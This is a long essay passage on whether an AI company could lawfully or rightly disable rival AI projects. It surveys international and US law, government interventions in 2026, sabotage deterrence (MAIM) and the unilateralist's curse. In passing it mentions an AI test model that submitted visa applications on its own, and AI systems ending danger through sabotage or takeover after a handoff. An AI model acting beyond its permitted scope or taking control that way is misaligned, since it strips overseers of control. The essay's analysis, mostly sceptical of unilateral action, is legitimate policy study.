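International law doesn't help a private company justify halting its rivals. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, only a state that another state has wronged may take *countermeasures* against that state, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make it stop. Training a powerful AI model doesn't break any treaty today, so even the US government would have trouble justifying countermeasures to stop it.

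Under the Commission's rules, a state is responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding test in 1986, when it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but wasn't responsible for everything they did. If a company acted alone, the United States might therefore not be responsible for the attack. But the court held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, so once Washington knew of the plan, it would be expected to stop the company.

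The government could instead license the attack, and several proposals would let companies hack with official approval.

- **The White House memo of August 2026.** Companies under contract to the Justice Department or Homeland Security could disrupt foreign criminals chosen by the government, after vetting and a $1 million deposit, according to WRVO's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). It doesn't change the hacking law.
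- **Senator Mike Lee's bill.** The president could issue letters of marque, which once allowed private ships to attack enemy vessels. Holders couldn't act against American citizens or entities, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*.
- **David Schweikert's bill of 2025.** This would revive the same letters for use mainly against foreign scam operations, as Combs (2026) explains in *Modern-day privateers*.

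Neither the memo nor the bills would help a company against its nearest rivals, which are American. A careless foreign laboratory wouldn't qualify either, unless officials could call it a criminal or a source of cyberattacks. An American licence also doesn't bind foreign courts. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, thinks these operations would almost certainly break the law of the countries where they happen, according to Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026). Employees who took part could face arrest whenever they travelled.

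### What directors owe their shareholders

Directors have much more freedom to slow their own company than to stop another. Judges in Delaware, the state where most large American companies are incorporated, rarely overrule directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in a decision. An ordinary company's board could defend a six-month pause as protecting its long-term value, since an AI disaster would hurt shareholders too. The board would be in more trouble if it said it didn't care about shareholders' returns. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware judge ruled against the controllers of Craigslist, who had said their measures against eBay, a minority shareholder, were meant to preserve the site's public-service culture.

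Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to balance shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". For a company that might build a dangerous AI, that last group includes almost everyone. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors failed to balance these interests, but in a listed company they need shares worth $2 million, or 2 per cent of the total if that is less. The duty therefore makes it easier for the board to stop development, but the public can't sue to enforce it.

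A company's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't allow its directors to break the law for a good cause. In Delaware, directors who knowingly make their company commit crimes breach their duty to it, even if they expect the company to profit. A board that approved sabotage could face shareholder lawsuits as well as prosecution. A director who resigned and reported the plan would be doing what the law expects.

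### Which plans need permission

| Plan | Can the company do it alone? | Permission it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing its own training, or giving up its lead | Yes | None |
| Giving rivals its safety methods | Yes | None |
| Keeping its best model to itself | Usually | None, though EU law may require a reason |
| Merging with a leading rival | No | Clearance from competition authorities, or a new law |
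| An agreed pause among competitors | Very risky | A new law or a government-sponsored agreement |
| Disabling a foreign project | No | A government order, which the target's country wouldn't recognise |
| Disabling or destroying American rivals' systems | No | A new law, beyond anything in the current proposals |

Some pivotal acts would fall in the top half of the table. Copying fifty consenting researchers into software would break none of these rules, nor would inventing an alignment method so cheap that everyone adopts it. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest four ways AI systems might end the danger after a handoff, of which only sabotage or a takeover is plainly a crime.

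The bottom rows are harder because the company would need permission from more than one state. The US government could authorise an operation against a laboratory in China, but the Chinese government would treat it as an American attack, since the company would be acting on American instructions. To act worldwide without breaking any country's law, the company would need the consent of every country where it had a target, and governments that could all agree to that could themselves order the laboratories to stop.

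## What governments do when one company pulls ahead

The US government doesn't need other countries' consent to control a company on its territory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the government would take charge before any company built superintelligence.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI helped a novice make a bioweapon or hacked critical systems. He expected a government project to build AGI to be running by 2027 or 2028. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on it, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private on paper and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed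 Martin do.

His main reason is military. He thinks superintelligence could make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that no state would leave such a technology to a start-up. A chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need employees to cooperate because AI would have replaced most of them. He also thinks a private company probably can't keep its weights from Chinese spies, and that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous months. Finally, he thinks somebody would have to stop other countries from building their own superintelligence, by offering them a share of the benefits and enforcing a ban on those who refused.

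Aschenbrenner agrees with many defenders of a leading company that a lead of months could be decisive and that the leader should spend some of it on safety, but he doesn't think a company would still be in charge by then. He isn't confident that a government would do the job well. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research and took until December 1941 to start a full-scale effort.

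*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared Aschenbrenner's essay with the evidence up to 21 May 2026. He had done well on technology, for example by predicting that electricity would limit data centre construction. Most of his political forecasts had failed so far. The laboratories hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided the trillions he predicted, and the government had loosened its controls on chip exports instead of tightening them. He was partly right about defence contracts, since Anthropic signed one worth $200 million and Claude became the first AI model authorised for classified networks. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these results are interim.

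Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, which lost 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made that forecast in a letter dated 24 November. Anthropic is one of the fund's largest bets. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that he thinks its annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions. So he is betting that Anthropic will still be making money for its shareholders at about the time he expected the government project to start. That fits the Boeing version of his forecast better than an outright seizure. His wife is Amodei's chief of staff, so he isn't a neutral judge of the company.

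### What Washington can compel

| Tool | What it could do to a leading company | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first; direct chips elsewhere | Untested as a way to take over AI development |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign customers and some foreign staff | Aimed at foreign access, not at training |
| Procurement blacklist | End its defence sales | Most of its customers are elsewhere |
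| Secrecy orders | Stop it publishing an invention | Mainly patent applications |
| Emergency powers | Block dealings with foreigners | Weak against a purely domestic business |
| Seizure with compensation | Replace the people in control | Legal authority and a fair price |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce materials and make companies accept contracts that national defence requires. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government could use the Act to monopolise the computing power for frontier training. Nobody outside the government project could then train a leading model, though companies would still belong to their shareholders. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but lawyers dispute whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts. President Biden used the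 Act in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Export controls are faster, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022 for chips going to China. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, so an order could also keep some of a laboratory's own researchers away from its model. Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review, which leaves companies mainly with constitutional arguments. In 1999 an appeals court panel accepted one such argument, holding that limits on exporting encryption code violated free speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided it.

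US secrecy law is a poor fit for AI. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor not to disclose the contents of a patent application, and more than 6,000 such orders are in force. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret instead of applying for patents largely avoids these orders. Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret no matter who produces it, and it could do the same for some AI research, but it hasn't.

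Emergency powers are strongest against foreign threats. The main statute, from 1977, lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The leading case on domestic use is Youngstown (1952). President Truman had seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't given him that power.

With Congress's approval, the US government can take almost any property if it pays "just compensation". *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost about $200 million, and taking 51 per cent would give the government control for $102 million.

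Taking control of Anthropic could cost the government much less relative to the company's size. If the government bought every ordinary share, for about $1.4 trillion at the valuation Anthropic was seeking when Porcaro wrote, the founders could still outvote it. It could instead seize only the two special shares that the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold. These shares determine who runs the company but carry no right to profits. Porcaro thinks a court would award some compensation for them, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim to compensation because Anthropic warned them that the trust could act against their financial interests.

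Porcaro calls this approach fairly novel and expects lawsuits. The price might also depend on what the government did after the seizure. The government seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and later had to pay one owner for some of the losses from running a mine under its orders. If it seized a laboratory and then paused it for a year, shareholders would surely cite that case. The government also can't seize the engineers, who could leave, as OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023.

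### Washington and the laboratories in 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in February because Amodei wouldn't drop the company's objections to using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Press reports at the time said the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but he instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

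Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

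The Washington ruling is awkward for a company that hopes to lead by being careful, because Anthropic's power to limit its own model counted against it. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would change Claude to stop it doing authorised military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers. Under the ruling, Anthropic lost defence business but could still sell to everyone else, including other federal agencies.

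The June dispute between Anthropic and the US government became public. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that people could get round the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the company's discussions said officials had asked for its views. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a day of tense calls in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials tried to get Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, the government imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to disable its newest models, including Fable 5, less than a week after its release (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*).

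*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company for the controls. Most of the published detail comes from officials, who had an interest in making the company look stubborn. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic was releasing new Fable models again by the autumn. Still, officials had used a law about foreign access without waiting for a court or Congress, and Americans lost access to a model too.

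In September the government turned to voluntary promises. Six companies signed a White House accord on the 29th that commits them to four layers of oversight. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists these as controls during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems found. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. At about the same time, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies and can compel them to hand over documents.

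Trump announced an AI Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At a meeting on 15 October, it adopted its charter and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force discussed no new laws at that meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

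One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, made the threat behind that warning explicit the next day. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building the system laboratories will use to report incidents. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use export controls and other executive powers on companies that don't work with the government. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports the example he gave from June, when he said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back. He also questioned companies that ask the government to stop them because they might do something dangerous to get there before their rivals.

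On 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. By the end of the year each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor for model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they aim to have held the board committee's first meeting, CNA (2026) reports. These are still promises, but officials can now check whether the companies meet the dates, and the companies know what Michael has threatened if they don't.

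The December meeting also covered a discovery with obvious military value. AI companies had found new results in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and military messages secret. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that the National Security Agency and two other government bodies put out a joint statement, and that eight companies urged everyone to move quickly to new kinds of encryption. The White House said the results posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies and the government worked together, and nobody had to be threatened. But the intelligence agencies were involved almost at once, roughly as Aschenbrenner expected they would be when AI produced something that mattered to them.

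### The argument over nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalisation from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. When readers thought he wanted to rescue the owners, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation.

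Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on their boards, which it could use to block harmful decisions, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. Sanders argues that the public has a claim to a share of the companies because they trained their models on what generations of people wrote and made.

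On the right, the usual argument for government involvement is Aschenbrenner's, about war and command. Trump's is more commercial. On 5 June he called a government partnership with the AI companies "a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A few weeks later OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $43 billion. Some people in the industry had expected something like this. In Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warns that firms which threaten white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military will bring nationalisation on themselves. In the same article, Altman says it might be better for a government to build AGI, though he thought that unlikely on the current path.

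Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects every version of government control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets show which ideas work because many firms can try them, and that officials would end up choosing the winners if the government owned part of the industry. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Steve Forbes adds that a government can't fairly regulate a business it partly owns. Thierer's argument is strong if the main harm from getting AI wrong is slower progress. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky's view that one failed experiment could kill everyone.

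In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026), Mike Masnick objects mainly to the people who would be in charge. He sees Trump's stakes as a demand for a cut of the business in return for leaving it alone, and asks how the public would ever get the money. Supporters of nationalisation on the left have a related difficulty, because if Ackerman's plan had gone ahead in 2026, the new owner of Claude would have been the government that blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

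The two kinds of public ownership would also affect safety differently. A stake without votes would give the government a share of the profits from developing AI quickly. If it owned half of a company worth $1.4 trillion and a long pause cut the company's value by a tenth, the pause would cost the government $70 billion. Voting shares would let the government order a pause, but it would have the same financial reason not to. Full nationalisation would remove the shareholders but not the race with China, and Barnett and Scher rated the danger of losing control as high in a US national project. Taking over one company also would not stop the others unless the government took their chips.

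### Sabotage by rival states

A foreign government that sees a company approaching a decisive advantage can't regulate it, but might attack it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, based a theory of deterrence on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

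Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a state which builds superintelligence first will either dominate the others or lose control of it. Its rivals can't accept either result. They can learn about the project from spies and satellites, because large training runs need large data centres. They can also stop it by corrupting a training run, attacking power plants or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centre. Since every power knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so all have a reason to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position. They want to make it more stable, for example by agreeing in advance how sabotage would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

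A rival's decision can be put as a simple inequality. Let *q* be the chance it gives the leading project of reaching dominance, *D* the harm it would suffer, *s* the chance that sabotage works, and *C* what the sabotage would cost, including retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when

*q* > *C* / (*sD*).

Suppose *D* is 100. A missile strike works four times in five, but its expected harm to the rival is 40 because it may start a war, so the rival would need to think dominance at least 50 per cent likely to justify it. A covert cyberattack works only one time in four, but its expected harm is 1 because it may go untraced, so a 4 per cent chance of dominance is enough to justify it. The numbers are invented, but a leading company should probably expect quiet sabotage long before anybody is sure that it is winning.

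The company is also an easier target than a state. It has no army to retaliate with and no embassy to negotiate through, and it can't sign an agreement that would reassure China. Other countries are deterred from firing missiles at its data centres because they expect the United States to treat such an attack as an attack on itself. If the company had defied Washington and was about to disable rivals on its own authority, that expectation would weaken and *C* would fall, just when other countries had the most reason to attack.

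Working for the government would not remove the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse says that even a US project would need a way to use its advantage without provoking adversaries or taking away their sovereignty, and that this may be impossible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project would rely on parts from supply chains in which China could hide tools for surveillance or sabotage. Moving those supply chains to the US would take years, much longer than any company's lead.

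In a 2025 reply, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence did. A nuclear power has to respond to an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on its own guess about someone else's research. Attacking too early may start a war over an ordinary product, and attacking too late achieves nothing. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that rivals can't see AI progress clearly enough, and that a strike might not stop a project spread over many sites. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that the Cold War powers also managed without perfectly clear red lines.

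The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the critics. The Soviet Union did not bomb American nuclear plants in the 1940s, and the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put more effort into a hidden weapons programme. In each case the weaker or more cautious side had time to build its own bomb or to try, but a state that believed it had only months might act more recklessly.

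MAIM matters to a leading company even if it isn't a reliable theory of peace. A plan that depends on keeping a three-month lead has a serious problem if there is a one in three chance that some state would damage the company's main data centre during the critical months.

### When the company stops being free to act

Anthropic has already lost some of its freedom. It can't sell to the Pentagon on its own terms, and in June it couldn't keep a model on the market. It can still choose what to train and when to pause. So far the government has interfered more with what the company supplies to others than with its research.

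The June controls were a response to a model whose safeguards people could get round. A company that wanted to stop every rival would need an AI far more capable than Fable 5, and would build many models at least as alarming before it got there. If officials acted on any one of them, the company would lose its independence before it had an AI that could stop its rivals. The government also took only days to act in June, far less than the roughly three months by which the leading company is ahead of its nearest American rival.

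The best reply is that officials can only react to what they know about. Anthropic has kept finished models to itself for months, and if AI research sped up enough, a company might go from a worrying model to a decisive one in that time. The record from 1939 to 1941 also shows how slowly a government can react to a danger it doesn't yet understand.

But the company would have to hide its progress from outside evaluators, the new auditors, its own staff and the firms that own its computers. In June the head of one of those firms raised the alarm with the White House. The company would also need factories, electricity and time to turn a better model into power over rivals, and those are hard to hide. A company might manage all this, but its plan would then depend on deceiving the one government able to protect it from other governments.

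A company that only wants to pause has more freedom to act. None of the tools in the table clearly lets the government force a company to train a more dangerous model, though the Defense Production Act might let it direct the company's chips to a less careful rival. The company can also publish safety methods and help write rules, but none of this ends the acute risk period by itself. A company that planned to end the period by force would very probably lose its freedom to act before it could carry out the plan.

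When Washington would step in depends on what officials can see inside the companies. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and the incident reporting that Michael is designing could cover unreleased models. If it does, Washington would have grounds to intervene while a dangerous model was still in training.

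## Whether a private company could have the right to act

Suppose no government steps in and the company can stop every other project. Whether it has the right to do so depends on three separate questions: whether the act itself is right, whether this company may be the one to do it, and whether other people have a duty to accept the result. Answering yes to one does not settle the next.

In ordinary life, some of the three can hold without the others. A man who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire does the right thing, any passer-by could rightly do the same, and the neighbour shouldn't stand in his way. But this gives him no say afterwards over who lives in the house.

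Tom Christiano, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, similarly distinguishes between being justified in forcing people to do something, being able to give them duties, and having a right to rule, under which they owe the ruler obedience. In one of his examples, an army that occupies a country because it has to stop a third country's aggression may be justified in using force on the inhabitants, but they may also be justified in trying to escape. A company that stopped its rivals might likewise have a good reason to use force without anyone being obliged to obey it.

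### What would give a company authority

On the consent theory, nobody has authority over an adult who hasn't agreed to that authority. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people are naturally equal in freedom, so nobody starts out under anyone else's command. A leading company's contracts with its customers cover only the use of a product, and rival laboratories and people who never use AI have agreed to nothing. Continuing to live under the company's rules wouldn't count as agreement either. David Hume compared that sort of consent to staying on a ship after being carried aboard asleep, when the only way off is to jump into the sea.

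The theory counts against governments almost as strongly. A. John Simmons and other philosophical anarchists conclude that existing states lack authority, because no state has the consent of everyone it commands. A defender of the company could say that it has no less authority than the US government. But Simmons doesn't think people may do whatever they like, since they often have to do what a just command requires because that is the just thing to do. On this view, a laboratory could have a duty to abandon a system likely to kill people, whoever told it to stop.

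Christiano also describes a democratic theory, in which an elected assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats citizens as equals when it makes the law. A company falls far short of this standard. At Anthropic, seven founders and five trustees largely determine who sits on the board. A law passed by Congress would give the company a democratic mandate, but only from Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population.

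John Rawls required less than actual consent. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that political power is legitimate when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Most people could probably endorse a rule against projects that might kill everyone, but the company would have trouble showing that a particular rival's project might do so. This is because Rawls wanted arguments about basic political questions to rely on common sense and uncontroversial science, and the danger from advanced AI is very controversial. Even the people who worked on *AI 2040* disagree widely about how large it is.

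The company's strongest argument for a right to act comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought authority was a service to the people under it. *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish version of a 2006 article of his, sets two conditions for legitimate authority. People must do better at following the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority than if they don't, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Drug safety usually meets both conditions, because experts know more than patients about which medicines are dangerous. At the scene of an accident, people should accept the authority of whoever can take charge of the rescue, since lives depend on coordination.

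A leading company might meet Raz's conditions on a narrow question, such as whether a rival's next training run is too dangerous. The rival's managers already have a reason not to kill anyone, and the company may have better tests. The company would have a much weaker claim to decide whether humanity should build superintelligence, since this may be a choice people need to make for themselves even if they make it badly. Raz also warned that drug law might lack authority if it served the drug companies, and an AI company would gain a great deal by ordering its competitors to shut down.

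Raz also required that people be able to find out, by a reasonable amount of inquiry, that an authority meets the conditions, which rules out secret plans. More inquiry is reasonable when the matter is more important, but if even that wouldn't show people that the conditions are met, the authority doesn't exist. A company that hides its best model and redacts the evidence evaluators find most informative can't meet this requirement. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can often find out whether even ordinary authorities meet the conditions. They may have good reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without having reason to believe that it is.

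Some critics think Raz's conditions for legitimate authority are too weak. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the first condition fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. His objection has some force in the AI case, because a company that turned out to be very good at judging AI risks could have authority under Raz's conditions over people who had never heard of it and had no way to remove it.

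### Rescue without authority

The strongest argument for acting doesn't depend on the company having authority. People may defend others from a deadly threat without holding any office or proving that the person causing it is wicked. If a driver loses control of a lorry heading for a crowd, a bystander may wreck the lorry to stop it, even if the driver believed that his brakes worked. By this reasoning, the company could have the right to stop a rival company's dangerous AI system even if the rival's engineers sincerely believe that it is safe.

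Locke gives this argument a political form. He thought that people with no common judge may each enforce the basic moral law, and that independent countries are in that position towards one another. Within a country, he allowed private force when an attack leaves no time to turn to the law. So the company would have its best case for acting against a foreign project that no court or treaty could reach. To act against an American rival, it would have to show that the US government had seen the evidence and failed to act, or couldn't act in time.

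If that did happen, it would be hard to argue that the company should wait. In the earlier example with five careless rivals, stopping them raises humanity's chance of survival from about 32 to 98 per cent. Deferring to a paralysed government would then mean accepting a much greater risk that billions of people die, out of respect for an institution that had already failed them. Most moral theories allow breaking many rules to prevent deaths on that scale.

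The right to defend others covers only what the defence requires. A plan to "burn all GPUs" would destroy chips in hospitals and universities whose owners threaten nobody, and the company would need a much stronger justification for harming them than for corrupting one dangerous training run. A rescue also ends, while keeping everyone from restarting dangerous training could take decades of issuing and enforcing orders, which amounts to governing. A right to rescue people doesn't include a right to govern them afterwards. So the argument from defending others supports a narrow act that gains some time much better than it supports the lasting control that most of these plans need.

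### The company as judge of its own case

Locke also saw that if everyone may enforce the moral law, people will judge their own cases and favour themselves. He thought government was the remedy. An AI company deciding whether its competitors are too dangerous to exist would very clearly be judging its own case.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a company's self-interest could matter. Suppose the company needs to act in one alarming situation out of ten. It recognises nine in ten of those cases, but it also convinces itself to act in three out of ten of the others, because acting would make it dominant. When it decides to act, it is right only a quarter of the time. A panel with nothing to gain that recognised the real cases equally well, but wrongly chose to act in only three out of a hundred of the others, would be right about three-quarters of the time.

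Good motives don't remove the problem. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might be used to make a very powerful bomb. He vowed to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, credit his decision with starting the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A company that acts because it fears a rival's unreleased model would be relying on the same kind of guess.

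In August, Sam Altman said that some people are so frightened by AI's risks that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would give up a lot of liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei, and Altman has commercial reasons to criticize him, but the worry applies equally to OpenAI.

An ordinary rescuer also has to answer for what he did. If he wrecks a lorry to stop it and its brakes turn out to have been fine, a court can examine the lorry and punish him. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the court. And if no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the company had prevented one or had crushed harmless competitors.

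### The unilateralist's curse

Even several companies with no selfish motives at all would act too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can do something that affects everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and the most optimistic person has probably overestimated its value. If each of *N* companies has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

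*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five companies each have an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. Once one has acted, it makes no difference that the other four were careful and correct.

When everyone has to agree, the curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. In the table, each of the five companies is also assumed to have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging a good act to be bad.

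| Who has to favour the act | Chance that a bad act goes ahead | Chance that a good act doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does well in both columns only if the voters' mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, every figure in the table would be 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that companies that judged the act wrong long ago may never have built the means to do it, so a vote among those able to act would leave out many of the people most opposed.

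A company that can't hold a vote can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a higher estimate of an act's value before going ahead. In one version of the model, where acts are worth nothing on average and estimates are typically off by 1, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. If four could, the threshold rises to 1.

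Several companies can try to gain a decisive advantage, and those most convinced that the world needs such an act have the strongest reason to prepare for it. This selection happens before any company has the power to act, so it applies even if, as a defender of the leading company might object, only one company at a time could have a decisive advantage and *N* is 1.

The same arithmetic also supports the company's case, because the most optimistic of the five could just as easily be wrong that its own powerful AI is safe to build. So the curse is a reason for somebody to have the power to stop a launch, and also a reason not to let any single competitor take that power.

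A more serious objection comes from history. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone helped.

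Some people who acted on their own judgment did lasting harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm, and they multiplied until they had ruined large areas of farmland. Nobody could reverse that release, whereas the government and voters were still free to respond to Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. A company that took away its rivals' ability to build AI would be closer to Austin, and might also take away other people's ability to object.

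### Private decisions about war and the climate

Private companies have already made decisions of this kind on a smaller scale. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk's SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet to occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this.

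Musk may have been right to refuse Starlink coverage for Ukraine's attack on the Russian fleet if the attack would have led to a wider war, or wrong if the fleet went on to kill people it otherwise couldn't have. Many people who can't decide whether he was right still feel that one businessman shouldn't have made the choice. Others think any supplier may decline to help with an attack. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive, which SpaceX disputed. Such an order is harder to defend on those grounds, because taking away something people depend on needs more justification than declining to provide it. Disabling a rival's computers needs more justification than either.

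In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over the service. But Elon Musk had already made the important decisions about its battlefield use in 2022 on his own.

The other case did almost no physical harm. In Mexico in 2022, Luke Iseman, founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, a gas that can cool the planet by helping to reflect sunlight. He thought it would be wrong not to try, and the company sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. In January 2023 Mexico said it would ban such experiments, and complained that he had acted without notifying the government or nearby communities or getting their consent.

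A few grams of gas couldn't change the weather, so Mexico was objecting mainly to who had decided to release it. If Iseman had released enough to cool the Earth by a degree, the complaint would have been much stronger, even if he had been right about the benefits. Every country would have had to live with a climate he had chosen, including any whose rains failed.

### What the public wants

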